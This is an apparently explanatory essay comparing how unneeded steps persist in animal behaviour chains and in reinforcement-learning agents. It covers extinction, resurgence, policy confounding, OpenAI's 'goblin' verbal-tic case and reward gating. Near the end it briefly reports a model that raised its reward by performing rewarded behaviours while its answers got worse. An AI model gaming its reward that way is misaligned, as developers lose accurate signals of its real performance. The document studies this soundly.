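Some repeated calls may have little to do with reward. *MEMTRACK* (2025) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that listed all its unread messages in its 11th tool call and again in its 23rd. Such repeats tended to come several turns apart, so the agent may have failed to use information from much earlier in its record.

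Training can also produce the opposite habit. The agents in *CUA-Gym* (2026), which learned to operate computer programs, at first took about one action per turn. During RL they began to combine predictable actions, such as clicking through a series of menus, and their average rose to between 1.4 and 1.9 actions per turn. Their attempts became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss of performance. Nobody had directly rewarded them for combining actions. The researchers attribute the change to a fixed limit on steps, because attempts that wasted turns were more likely to reach it and earn less.

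None of these counts tests the nearest-door problem. *HiPER* (2026) applies options to language-model agents, with a higher level that chooses a subgoal and a lower level that chooses the actions to reach it. Such an agent could complete a subgoal in a way that makes the next one harder. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare the effort each subgoal takes with the effort the whole task takes, as the table for the two doors does.

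## Why do incidental behaviours outlast the reward that taught them?

An unwanted step rarely disappears as soon as a trainer stops rewarding it or a designer corrects the reward that taught it. In an animal it usually fades, at a rate that depends on the rest of the chain, but it can come back after it seems to have gone. A trained agent may keep an unneeded step at full strength indefinitely.

### How one response weakens another

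Eric Thrailkill and Mark Bouton studied what happens to one response in a chain when the other is no longer rewarded. They trained 32 hungry rats on the chain of pull, light, press and pellet. An extra light by the hanging chain signalled when to pull. Some rats learned the two responses in the opposite order. By the end of training, each step took four responses on average. One rat never learned the chain and was dropped from the study.

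Three groups of rats then saw the lever light 120 times over four sessions, without getting a pellet. These groups differed in what they could do while the light was on, and a fourth group was only handled. Finally, all the rats saw the light by the hanging chain 30 times, but pulling it now produced neither the lever light nor food.

| During extinction | Average time the lever light stayed on | Pulling in the final test |
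|---|---|---|
| Lever and hanging chain both present | 16.6 seconds | Reduced |
| Only the lever present | 17.6 seconds | Normal at first, then fell faster |
| Neither present | 20 seconds | About normal overall |
| Handling only | No light | Normal |

Pressing without reward therefore weakened pulling. Rats with both devices could also have pulled without reward during extinction, which might have weakened pulling directly, but the rats with only the lever could not pull.

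Seeing the lever light without being able to press had little effect on pulling, even though these rats saw the light for longest. If the rats had pulled because the light was valuable, this group should have pulled less too. Under the learning rule of Enquist and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.1, the light would have lost 99% of its value after 44 showings without food. This suggests that the rats' pulling depended on what they had learned about the press, and not only on the value of the light. The light may still have reinforced pulling earlier, which the test couldn't rule out because pulling no longer turned the light on.

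Thrailkill and Bouton ruled out some simpler explanations with another 32 rats, which learned two chains. Each began with a different lever and ended with either a chain pull or a nose poke, and both earned the same pellets. The experimenters then extinguished one of the final responses in half the rats. These rats pressed the lever that had led to that response less than the other lever, which they pressed about as much as rats that had only been handled. Frustration or a loss of interest in the pellets should have reduced pressing on both levers.

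In earlier experiments, Thrailkill and Bouton found that extinguishing the first response in a chain also weakened the one that followed it, but again only if the rats could make the first response during extinction. They concluded that rats link the two responses directly, so learning to hold back one makes the other less likely.

This is more than Enquist and colleagues' model predicts. In that model, the value of pulling changes only when the animal pulls and then experiences the result, so extinguishing the press separately would leave pulling unchanged until the rat ran through the chain again. The same is true of an RL agent that stores a separate value for each action.

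A link of this kind may also form with a response that the task doesn't require. The rats that licked a water spout before pressing a lever licked less for a while after experimenters removed the lever. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* reports that López-Tolsa and Pellón's laboratory has replicated this effect several times and that it depends on the order of the two behaviours. The useful step, as well as the food, may therefore help maintain the unneeded step before it.

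With long training, a step in a chain can apparently become a habit that continues even after the animal has learned that the next step no longer brings reward. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues, in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman*, found that extinguishing the later response reduced the earlier one in rats with moderate training, but not in rats with extended training. People who had learned only one chain also became insensitive to this extinction with long training, but those who had learned three chains remained sensitive however long they trained.

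### A response that returns with its chain

Extinction does not erase what an animal has learned. After an animal stops making a response in one place, the response often reappears when the animal returns to where it learned it. Behaviour analysts call this renewal. In a chain, the preceding response can have the same effect as the place.

Steinfeld, Alcalá and colleagues (2019), in *Renewal in a heterogeneous behavior chain*, taught rats a two-response chain and then extinguished the final response separately. When the experimenters put that response back in the chain, the rats began making it again, unless the earlier response had also been extinguished.

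Trott (2016), in *Renewal of an Extinguished Behavior in the Context of a Preceding Response*, tested whether any earlier response from training could revive an extinguished one simply by making the session resemble training. After rats had learned two chains, Trott extinguished both final responses, then let the rats make each one after either of the earlier responses. A final response returned only after the response that had preceded it in training.

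The signals can matter too. Steinfeld and colleagues also showed some rats the first signal of the chain without letting them respond to it. This weakened the return of the final response and, unexpectedly, of the earlier response. Thrailkill and Bouton had found no such effect when they showed rats the second signal alone, so a signal at the start of a chain may work differently from one in the middle.

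All of these responses were needed to get food, so applying the results to unneeded steps is an inference. Suppose a rat rears between pulling the chain and pressing the lever. If the experimenter extinguishes rearing in separate sessions, pulling the chain could still bring rearing back, because the rat has always reared after pulling.

### Searches that seldom pay

How long a response lasts also partly depends on how reliably it used to be rewarded. A detection dog's work is a chain in which searching leads to a target odour, and alerting the handler to the odour earns food or a toy. Real targets are rare, so a dog may search for hours without a reward.

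Thrailkill and other researchers modelled this with rats in 2016. One response represented the search and produced a signal, and another represented the alert and earned a pellet. Rats that had sometimes searched without finding a target kept searching longer in extinction than rats that had always found one. Longer searches in training also made the rats more persistent. Searching declined mainly with the number of unrewarded searches, and less with the total time spent searching. An unneeded step that an animal performs only occasionally could therefore take a long time to fade. Free pellets during extinction also prolonged searching, but only in rats that had received free pellets during training.

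In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues tested the idea with dogs. Each dog sniffed three ports and held its nose in one for four seconds to report smokeless powder, a propellant. If it smelled none, it had to check all three ports and then stay away from them for four seconds. Only a correct alert earned food. Nine dogs trained with the powder present on 90% of trials. For another nine, the researchers lowered this proportion in steps to 20%, taking each step only after a dog was at least 85% accurate in two sessions.

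The researchers then tested all 18 dogs in a different room, with powder on only 10% of trials. The dogs that had trained with rarer targets were more accurate, found more of the targets and began searching sooner. In a second experiment, 23 working detection dogs averaged 67% accuracy when targets were that rare. After training, the group given progressively rarer targets reached 93%, compared with 82% for the group that had continued with targets on 90% of trials. These figures include correct reports that no target was present, so some of the gain may have come from practice at giving that report. But persistence probably helped too, since the dogs trained with rarer targets in the first experiment found more of them.

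One reason these behaviours persist is that an animal used to frequent failures has less evidence that anything has changed when it fails again. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.1% if 90% of searches normally succeed, but 51% if only 20% do.

Incidental behaviours are often rewarded only intermittently, because the coincidences that reward them don't happen every time. Skinner's pigeon had received food after only some of its hops, and it then hopped more than 10,000 times without food. Intermittent reward can keep a useless movement going in the same way that it keeps a dog searching.

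### When an old routine comes back

An animal may also return to an old routine when a newer one is no longer rewarded, which is called resurgence. Epstein (1985) gave four pigeons three keys and first rewarded them for pecking the right-hand key, then only for pecking the middle one. By the tenth session of this second stage, the birds no longer pecked the right-hand key. When Epstein stopped all rewards, they pecked the middle key about 2,000 times in 40 minutes. As this pecking declined, they pecked the right-hand key about 900 times in the next 20 minutes. They rarely pecked the left-hand key, which had never produced a reward.

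Whole sequences can return as well. Sánchez-Carrasco and Nieto (2005), in *Resurgence of three-response sequences in rats*, rewarded six rats for pressing two levers in a particular order. Three had to press right, left, right, and the other three right, left, left. After 50 sessions, both groups had to press the left lever three times instead, and they learned to do so on nearly every trial. Ten sessions later, the experimenters stopped all rewards.

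The rats' behaviour became more varied, but in each group the sequence learned in the first stage increased more than any other. A general increase in variety cannot explain this, because the two groups had learned different sequences. Three left presses remained the most common sequence overall, although its share fell by 72 percentage points in one group and 48 in the other.

Rewards don't have to stop completely for this to happen. Pontes and Abreu-Rodrigues (2016), in *Reappearance of Sequences with Different Number of Responses*, describe an experiment by Bachá-Méndez and colleagues in which rats could always earn food with some two-press sequence. When the experimenters changed which sequence earned food, all four rats went back to their first sequence, although it was no longer rewarded. A trainer who changes the requirements of a chain may therefore see a step from an earlier version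 return.

The evidence for longer sequences is weaker. Villas-Bôas (2006) taught rats four different sequences of four presses and then stopped the rewards. The old sequences reappeared, but there was no evidence that they were more frequent than other four-press sequences.

Pontes and Abreu-Rodrigues had a similar problem with students, who pressed two keys in sequences of three or five presses. The three-press sequences returned more often than the five-press ones, but the researchers did not count either as resurgence because the comparison sequences appeared even more often. There are 32 possible sequences of five presses, so a student pressing at random for 100 trials would produce each one about three times.

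Unneeded responses can return along with useful ones. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment by Diaz and colleagues in which rats learned to press the middle lever of seven. They also pressed the levers on either side, less often the further each was from the middle. The experimenters then rewarded pulling a chain instead. When they finally stopped rewarding anything, the rats started pressing levers again in much the same pattern, including the less useful presses to either side.

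### Why training leaves a free step alone

Unneeded steps persist in reinforcement learning agents for simpler reasons. On average, training does not discourage a step that doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, and if a step reduces it slightly, training discourages the step but can take a very long time to remove it.

Suppose a policy decides once per attempt whether to perform a habit, which it does with probability *p*. Averaging the policy-gradient updates over attempts with and without the habit gives

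average change in the habit's score = −α × *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where α is the learning rate and *c* is how much the habit reduces the return. In the key-door task, for example, ten wasted steps cost 0.03. With α at 0.1, an agent that wastes them half the time lowers the habit's score by 0.00075 per attempt. At 99%, the change is only 0.00003, because attempts without the habit are so rare.

At these rates, the habit takes about 2,200 attempts to fall from 80% to 50%, and about 36,000 to fall from 99% to 50%. The calculation models the habit as a single choice with its own score and leaves out random variation, which could speed up or reverse the decline.

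When a habit reduces reward only slightly, GRPO can correct it faster, because it magnifies small differences in reward, as it did with split steps. If only one of eight successful attempts leaves out the habit, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, however small its gain in reward. But when the habit has a probability of 99%, every attempt includes it in about 92% of groups of eight. In the other groups, differences in reward between success and failure can hide the small gain from leaving it out.

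During extinction, every unrewarded response can weaken a pigeon's habit, but the agent still receives its full reward for the task, and the habit shares the credit. Removing a bonus that once favoured the habit only returns the agent to the case where the step leaves its total reward unchanged or slightly lower.

### The agent's usual route

Training can also hide the situations in which a habit would fail. Miguel Suau and colleagues named this problem policy confounding in 2023. Early in training, an agent tries many actions and sees many parts of the environment. As it improves, it repeats the same successful routes, and features that have no general connection with the reward begin to predict it on those routes.

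One example is a maze in which a signal at the start indicates which of two goals will give a reward. At first, the agent has to remember the signal until it reaches a fork. Once it regularly takes one route after one signal and a different route after the other, its position also indicates which signal it saw. It then no longer has to remember the signal and can choose a goal by position. If it slips from one route onto the other, it goes to the wrong goal.

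The agent that pushes at a door without its key has learned the same kind of habit. It would lose the habit if it often reached the door without the key and failed to open it, but it rarely arrives without the key because it usually succeeds in getting it first.

Suau and colleagues suggested keeping this contrary evidence available through more exploration, more varied environments and training on stored experience from earlier policies. *Breaking Habits*, the 2025 paper with the corridor task, shows by derivation and experiment that updates based on the advantage reduce the problem, because they give less weight to actions the policy already takes habitually. This weakens misleading correlations, but an agent still cannot learn from situations it never meets.

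The habits in these studies depend on the wrong cue, and the actions are often useful on the normal route. A useless step could survive in the same way, because an agent that always performs it has no recent experience of leaving it out.

Once developers stop updating a model's parameters, its habits no longer fade. An instruction may suppress a habit in one conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same parameters. The habit can change only when developers train the model further or build a new one, and that training can also spread it.

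### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of the language models behind ChatGPT, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was usually harmless, and it caused no sudden drop in test scores that would have pointed to a particular change in training.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few examples asked colleagues to include the words in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words did not yet seem common enough to cause alarm.

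A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to another investigation, in which analysts found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was strengthening the habit.

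To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The main problem was therefore that the reward itself favoured the words, not that they got chance credit as part of a whole answer. The wall bonus in *Roller Champions* similarly favoured skating on walls. OpenAI wanted playful writing, and the model had in effect learned from the reward that mentioning creatures was a good way to be playful.

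This did not explain why the words also appeared in answers without the Nerdy instructions, since OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present. The investigators therefore tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that the creature words increased in both at the same time, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instructions to answers without them.

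The parallel increase is good evidence of transfer, though training the same model with and without the reward would provide stronger evidence. The transfer could have happened because the same parameters produce metaphors with and without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during RL for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If some of those answers mention creatures, the model learns to mention them more often, and later sets of examples may contain even more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as words of the same kind, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

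Imitation can preserve a habit without any further reward. Suppose 4% of a model's answers mention a creature, and developers choose answers for fine-tuning without considering whether they do. A new model that copies the chosen answers will also mention creatures in 4% of its own. If answers with creatures are 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, the share rises to 5.9% in the next model, then to 8.6% and 12.3% in the two after that. OpenAI did not publish figures showing how much of the actual increase came from this repeated fine-tuning and how much from the reward.

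Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, because users could no longer choose the setting in which the habit was strongest. The drop therefore does not show that the model had begun to lose the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered training data that contained them.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Withdrawing the personality from the product was therefore not enough to remove the behaviour from later models. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found and corrected the cause, so this is not a clean test of whether the habit can outlast its reward.

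In this case, the effects of a single reward for style passed through successive stages of training. There was no chain of task steps in which the creature words could link one required action to the next. The case shows how a rewarded habit can spread to other settings and into new training data, but not whether a useless tool call or a detour in an agent's work would spread as easily.

OpenAI employees noticed the references to creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. To limit these references, OpenAI added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before a user's request. The instruction does not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the references to goblins.

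## How do animal trainers find and remove unwanted steps?

OpenAI could find the goblins by searching its models' answers for the word. Animal trainers have no text to search, so they have to decide which extra movements to look for, then watch for them and count them. They have developed procedures for doing this and for removing the extra steps they find. Most of these procedures rest on practitioners' experience, but researchers have tested a few, mainly with children in applied behaviour analysis, the use of behaviour analysis in teaching and care.

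### Finding the extra step

The trainer first defines the wanted response exactly, so that anything else between the cue and the reward stands out. A dog trainer might define a sit as hindquarters on the floor within two seconds of the cue, with both front paws still. A spin before the sit is then an extra step, even if the sit itself is perfect. Researchers also define behaviour exactly before they count it. In *An Evaluation of the Effects of Immediate Prompting After Challenging Behavior Occurs*, Shukukani (2023) recorded how often a boy hit his head, counting a hit only if it came from at least ten centimetres away. Two observers' counts agreed by 97% on average.

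Next, the trainer films the sessions. Susan Garrett, who has taught dog owners for 30 years, looks in her videos for any behaviour that becomes more frequent. In one of her examples, a dog learns to touch a target on the ground with its nose. A paw often moves as the head goes down, so rewarding the nose touch makes the paw movement more common too. Garrett calls these "cheap" behaviours, because they take so little effort that the trainer may not notice them.

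An increase in how often an unwanted step occurs is better evidence that training has strengthened it than high frequency alone. Garrett sees many Shetland sheepdogs spin or bark before they sit or lie down, so a spin in the first session may just be typical of the breed. If a dog spins before two sits out of ten at first and nine out of ten a week later, training has more likely strengthened the spin, although rising excitement could produce the same increase.

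The trainer can then test whether the task still succeeds without the extra movement, either by rewarding the repetitions in which the dog happens to leave it out or by making it impossible for a while. If the dog does just as well, the movement is unnecessary. If the dog does worse, the movement may be useful to it, like the routines that help pigeons wait. Garrett's late husband never ran this test at traffic lights. When he stopped late at night at a light with a sensor in the road, he would wait about ten seconds and then creep forward, and the light would change. Garrett asked him to stay still once to see whether it would change anyway, but he always moved.

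Garrett also calculates how many attempts earn a reward and how many rewards the dog gets per minute. She would not want a success rate of 20%, or two rewards in ten attempts, to last more than one session. The right number of rewards per minute depends on the task, since a puppy learning to touch a hand can earn 15 or 20 while a dog running 50 yards cannot. But if a dog nips or barks as it works and earns only four or five rewards a minute, she suspects the task is too hard. The remedy is to teach in smaller steps.

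The step that visibly goes wrong may not be the faulty one. Laura VanArendonk Baugh, a trainer interviewed by the online school Fenzi Dog Sports Academy, gives the example of a dog that doesn't bring the object back in a retrieve. A poorly learned later step can weaken an earlier one, much as extinguishing the press weakened the pull in Thrailkill and Bouton's rats.

### Watching the whole loop

Loopy training, a method developed by the horse trainer Alexandra Kurland, makes detecting unwanted steps part of the teaching. Kurland and St Peter (2022), in *Connecting animal trainers and behavior analysts through loopy training*, describe it as refining the exchanges between animal and handler into predictable cycles. In each cycle, the trainer gives a cue, the animal responds, the trainer clicks, and the animal eats the food and is ready to start again. For example, the trainer gives a cue,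 the horse backs up several steps, and the trainer clicks, feeds it and repeats the cue.

The trainer adds nothing until the loop is clean. According to Mary Hunter's notes on Kurland's teaching, *Alexandra Kurland and Loopy Training* (2010), a clean loop contains no unwanted behaviour, and the animal goes through it smoothly and without hesitation. This applies after the click as well as before it. If a horse backs up perfectly, earns a click and then searches the trainer's pockets, the loop isn't clean.

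Once the loop is clean, the trainer should ask for slightly more. If it stays messy, the trainer looks for the cause. Bloom (2010), in *Loopy Training*, suggests checking whether the task is too hard, whether the click and food come promptly, whether the food arrives in a suitable place and whether the loop makes sense.

A trainer can join two clean loops into a chain. Once the horse backs up and lowers its head on separate cues, the trainer cues backing, then head lowering, and clicks only at the end. The cue for head lowering now works like the light above the rat's lever and may strengthen any extra movements the horse makes while backing, so the trainer has to wait until those are gone before giving it.

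The way a trainer delivers food can determine whether a loop is clean. Hunter describes a research project at the University of North Texas in which a dog ran across a room to touch a target. Its trainer tossed each treat into a bowl at her feet, and the loop was clean. To deliver the food more precisely, she began dropping it down a plastic pipe. After the next click, the dog stopped, looked at her, paused and touched the target again. It tried several more times and then gave up. The click had apparently become a cue to watch for the toss.

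Trainers also prevent extra steps by choosing where to deliver food. Hunter advises feeding a horse where its head would be if it were standing correctly, so that it has to move into position to eat. Bloom tosses a treat away from a sitting dog so that the dog gets up and is ready for another cue. In Fenzi Dog Sports Academy's *Loopy Listening*, the trainer Helene Lawler recommends placing the reward where it sets the dog up for the next response.

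Kurland and St Peter link the method to laboratory research and set out questions for future studies. Loopy training as a whole is still based on trainers' experience.

### Ending the attempt and retraining one link

*Understanding Behavior Chains* (Fenzi, 2014) gives three reasons why a dog adds a step. The dog may enjoy the step, find it easier than what the trainer wanted, or have learned that the trainer wants it. Whatever the reason, Denise Fenzi, who trains dogs for competition, ends the attempt when the extra step appears. If a dog stops to sniff on its way to a dumbbell, for example, she interrupts the retrieve and starts again. This should work less well for sniffing than for a pointless spin, because the dog has already enjoyed the sniff.

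Too many failed attempts could weaken the steps the trainer wants to keep. In *Analysis of factors that affect responding in a two-response chain*, Kuhn, Lerman and colleagues (2006) found that extinction generally reduced both responses in children with developmental disabilities. A dog whose attempts usually end early is in a similar position, because its correct steps seldom lead to food. Fenzi therefore makes sure a dog can do each step fluently before she joins them, so that when she ends an attempt, the dog knows how to earn the reward on the next one.

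If a dog keeps failing at the same point, Fenzi takes that link out and works on it separately. She did this in a filmed session with a dog called Lyra, who was learning to heel (walk close beside her and look up). Lyra failed three times within about 12 seconds, succeeded once, and then failed again at the same place. Fenzi took Lyra to the gate where she had failed and asked only for the last step, walking more slowly than usual. After a minute, Fenzi put the step back into the sequence, and Lyra completed the whole sequence just before the three-minute mark.

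One session can't show how long such an improvement lasts. Kuhn and colleagues provide more general evidence with a procedure called unchaining, which breaks the connection between the two responses in a chain. The first response declined, but the second did not. A trainer would want the same result when the first response is unnecessary. But both responses in the experiment were part of the chain from the start, so it is an inference that unchaining would also weaken a step the animal had added by accident.

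### A paw lifted before a retrieve

Fenzi's example of an accidental extra involves a dog that has to wait beside its handler until she sends it to fetch a dumbbell. One day the dog happens to lift a paw just before she sends it. Fenzi expects it to lift its paw no more or less often after that unless the handler strengthens the behaviour, for example by giving the dog a biscuit just as the paw goes up.

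The cue to fetch might also strengthen the paw lift if it has become a conditioned reinforcer, so the handler has to watch the dog's paws when she gives the cue as well as when she feeds the dog.

Fenzi's procedure has four steps:

1. The handler decides whether the paw matters. If she doesn't mind it, she can leave it alone.
2. She practises the stay without the retrieve and rewards the dog only while its paw is down. If the paw comes up, she resets the dog and tries again.
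3. Once the dog understands this, she puts the stay back before the retrieve.
4. If the paw comes up during the full exercise, she ends the attempt.

Resetting the dog is safer than waiting for it to lower its paw and then feeding it immediately. That could teach the dog to lift the paw and then lower it for food, like the dog that jumps and then sits. Waiting for a few seconds of stillness before feeding would reduce this risk further.

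The lift may return when the trainer brings back the dumbbell, as extinguished responses did when rats went back to the full chain. Success in separate practice therefore doesn't guarantee success in the full exercise, so in the fourth step the trainer withholds the retrieve whenever the lift returns.

If a dog lifts a paw, Garrett suggests teaching it to keep its front paws on a target. The dog can't lift a paw while doing this, but the handler will eventually have to remove the target. Both remedies come from the trainers' experience, and neither trainer reports how many dogs their remedy has worked for.

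### More correct work before the reward

A trainer who lets an attempt continue after an error can still weaken the reward's effect on that error by requiring more correct responses, or more time, before giving the reward. Experiments support this method better than most of the others. The changeover delay reduced students' useless button presses, and a similar rule stopped useless pecking in pigeons.

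Fenzi describes a dog that heels for 13 steps, looking around on the fourth and lagging from the sixth to the ninth. The last four are excellent, so the handler gives it a reward. Fenzi warns that this rewards the errors too. Killeen's estimate for most of his pigeons gives a rough idea of how much. If it applied to a dog's steps, the share of the reward's effect that each step received would be

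share = 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps between it and the reward. The four excellent steps would together get 68%, the four lagging steps 22% and the glance 2%.

With a beginner, Fenzi interrupts the error, helps the dog back into position and rewards it after only one or two more correct steps. Ignoring the interruption, the error's share under the same formula would still be 19% after one step or 14% after two. Waiting longer would reduce this share but give the dog more chances to fail. Fenzi prefers an early success that protects the dog's confidence.

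### Rewarding something else, or asking sooner

Besides withholding rewards, a trainer can reward a behaviour that rules out the extra one. For the dog that hits a target with its nose and paw together, Garrett raises the target so that the dog can reach it without moving its feet. She then gradually lowers the target and puts a barrier in front of the dog, so that it would have to lift its paw over the barrier to hit the target with it. If a dog nips its handler while heeling, she suggests having it carry something for a while.

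Rewarding an alternative may not be enough if the unwanted behaviour still earns a reward. In functional communication training, a therapist teaches someone to ask for whatever their problem behaviour gets them, such as a toy or a break. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* summarises work by Hagopian and colleagues with 21 people. In 11 cases, the request and the problem behaviour at first earned the same thing. Problem behaviour did not fall by 90% in any of the 11, and on average it rose by 17.4%. The researchers then added extinction, punishment or both.

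The trainer can also cue the wanted behaviour before the unwanted one begins. VanArendonk Baugh recommends this for the dog that jumps up so that it will be told to sit. If the owner gives the cue while the dog is still approaching, the dog can earn its treat without jumping. In Kiki Yablon's *Redirect or Preempt?*, the trainer first identifies what sets off the behaviour, including the time, place and people present. Sometimes it is enough to remove the trigger, for example by closing the blinds so that a dog can't see the passers-by it barks at.

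Yablon describes Crash, a rescue dog that barked while its owners cooked and ate. Over three sessions in a month, Crash learned to go to a mat and lie there in different settings. The trainer then chopped a carrot and gave Crash pieces for staying on the mat. Food preparation could now become a cue for lying down instead of barking. This is a single case, but experiments with children also provide some support for early prompting.

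### Signals that mark an error

Some trainers use a word or sound, called a no-reward marker, to tell the dog that it has made a mistake and won't get a reward. Supporters say this keeps the dog from repeating the mistake. In an episode of her podcast, Shaped by Dog (2024), Garrett reports this argument but says she tries never to use a no-reward marker.

Fenzi compares an error marker to a click in reverse, but she considers bad timing more harmful with the marker than with a click. A mistaken click gives the dog a biscuit it didn't earn, whereas a mistaken error marker may discourage the dog from trying. She would never use one while first teaching a behaviour, but she allows it for dogs that are ready to compete and know every part of the exercise.

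Bay Woof's *Should You Ignore Your Dog's Mistakes?* describes a 2015 experiment by Naomi Rotenberg. Dogs that heard a marker after mistakes gave significantly fewer correct responses than dogs whose mistakes the trainer ignored. Both groups showed equal signs of stress, so the study gives stronger evidence that markers slow learning than that they upset dogs. In Life As Human's *Doggone It When Is Your Dog Wrong*, a trainer who kept records on one dog, Tiramisu, found that saying "nope" did not speed up learning. Tiramisu also became less willing to work for long periods.

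These results are evidence against using error markers during early learning, but they don't test Fenzi's use of them with experienced dogs. Bay Woof concludes that trainers should ignore mistakes. In a chain, this could reinforce the mistake, because a dog that makes one and then finishes the task still gets its reward.

Trainers can end an attempt without an error marker. Life As Human's *Helping Your Dog Get It Right* describes the "least reinforcing stimulus", a procedure that Mike Scarpuzzi, head trainer at Sea World, introduced in 1991. The trainer does not respond to the mistake, then gives the animal another chance to earn a reward.

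Fenzi instead interrupts the dog cheerfully. She moves toward it, talks to it and perhaps shows it the food it has missed, then restarts the exercise as fast as possible. She finds that the dog stays keen and soon learns that the interrupted attempt won't earn food. But the attention and quick restart could also reward the mistake. A trainer can check by tracking whether the mistake becomes less common.

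Fenzi sometimes lets an error pass. She rewards the dog if the handler gave the wrong cue, because the dog had no way to be right. She also describes Lumen, a dog with so little interest in food that she could take 15 seconds to eat one treat. Lumen's trainer ignored mistakes to keep her moving, since restarting would have discouraged her. Lumen eventually scored 99 out of 100 at a trial, but then failed another test. Fenzi acknowledges that ignoring mistakes usually produces less accurate chains, because the dog practises its errors before each reward.

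Simply withholding the reward can also cause an extinction burst, a temporary surge in the behaviour. VanArendonk Baugh expects a dog that has learned to jump to get the "sit" cue to jump harder when the cue stops coming. If the owner then gives in and says "sit", the cue rewards the harder jump. Yablon warns that ignoring a dog can frustrate it, and says a dog with other well-rewarded behaviours may try one of those instead.

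### Does redirecting feed the behaviour?

Yablon argues that when a dog puts its paws on a kitchen counter and its owner tells it to sit, the cue may reward the dog for putting its paws up, possibly even if no treat follows the sit. Her own dog barks at her most evenings while dinner is cooking, and she still redirects it by sending it to its mat and giving it a chew or a game. She expects it to bark again the next day, and has accepted the barking as a reasonable request.

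Researchers have studied the same problem in functional communication training. When a child hits or bites, the therapist may immediately prompt the child to ask for a toy and then hand it over. The child could learn to ask instead of hitting, or to hit and then ask.

Prompting a child to ask properly right after a problem behaviour has had mixed results. Shukukani's review describes a 1996 study by Shukla and Albin in which immediate prompts combined with extinction reduced problem behaviour almost to zero. In a 1990 study by Wacker and colleagues, however, immediate prompts led to more problem behaviour than a time-out did. Other researchers put a brief time-out between the problem behaviour and the prompt to keep the two from forming a chain. But if the child asks properly during the time-out and gets nothing, the request may weaken too.

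Landa, Hanley and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Prompting Immediately After Problem Behavior Occurs*, tested the timing of prompts with four children who had severe problem behaviour. Two showed little problem behaviour and asked at close to the best possible rate when prompted immediately. A third did not learn to ask until the researchers delayed the prompts. The delay made the fourth child's problem behaviour escalate. Shukukani reports that this child improved when the researchers prompted immediately, both when they interrupted access to the reward and after any problem behaviour.

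Shukukani then tested immediate prompts with Luke, a five-year-old who hit his head, scratched and bit when an adult took away his Lego. In the baseline phases, he got the toy back only when he did these things. During training, he got it back by handing over a picture card, with a prompt if necessary. The table includes only the cards he handed over without a prompt.

| Phase | Problem behaviours per minute | Unprompted requests per minute |
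|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 1.12 | 0 |
| First training | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Second baseline | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Second training | 0.12 | 1.16 |

Luke's problem behaviour fell each time training began and rose when the old rule returned, so the training clearly worked. It is less clear whether the immediate prompts after problem behaviour caused the improvement. The therapist also prompted Luke if he hadn't asked for the toy within three seconds of losing it. In earlier tests, he had never hit his head sooner than 11 seconds after losing the toy, or become aggressive sooner than 19. So he could often have got the toy back before he would normally have started hitting.

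Early prompts may also explain why redirecting doesn't always create a chain. A child who can ask unprompted gets the toy sooner by asking straight away than by hitting first. But if the adult always waits for the hitting before prompting, the child may never learn that asking alone is enough.

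## Which of the trainers' remedies work on reinforcement learning agents?

Several of the trainers' remedies have close counterparts in RL, although researchers mostly developed these to raise success rates, not to remove useless steps. The online post *Alignment Fine-Tuning* (17 December 2025) compares the two kinds of training and suggests ways to train language models to behave as their developers intend. It was written by a neuroscientist who posts as foodforthought and has trained rats and mice for 20 years.

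Three of the post's proposals are relevant to unneeded steps. Trainers would mark exactly where a model's reasoning goes right or wrong, let the model try again immediately from that point, and vary the training conditions so that it doesn't learn to depend on irrelevant cues. The post reports no experiments. It mentions forward and backward chaining only in a list of ideas it left out because they seemed either widely used already or less promising.

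### Withholding reward from a flawed attempt

When a dog adds a step, Fenzi ends the attempt, so the rest of the chain earns nothing. RL designers often do something similar with a gate, which pays for intermediate steps only if the whole task succeeds. *StructReward* (2026) uses this reward:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution. If the other scores also run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer gets at most 0.10, however high its "steps" score. A right answer in the right format gets between 0.35 and 1.21.

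*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with RL, describes a model that raised its reward by performing rewarded behaviours while its answers got worse. This stopped when the developers added a gate, rewarding the behaviours only when the answer was correct. The gate worked because partly correct answers also counted. If nearly every attempt fails, a gate that requires fully correct answers blocks nearly all the step rewards, and the agent has little to learn from. Garrett has a similar concern about dogs that seldom succeed.

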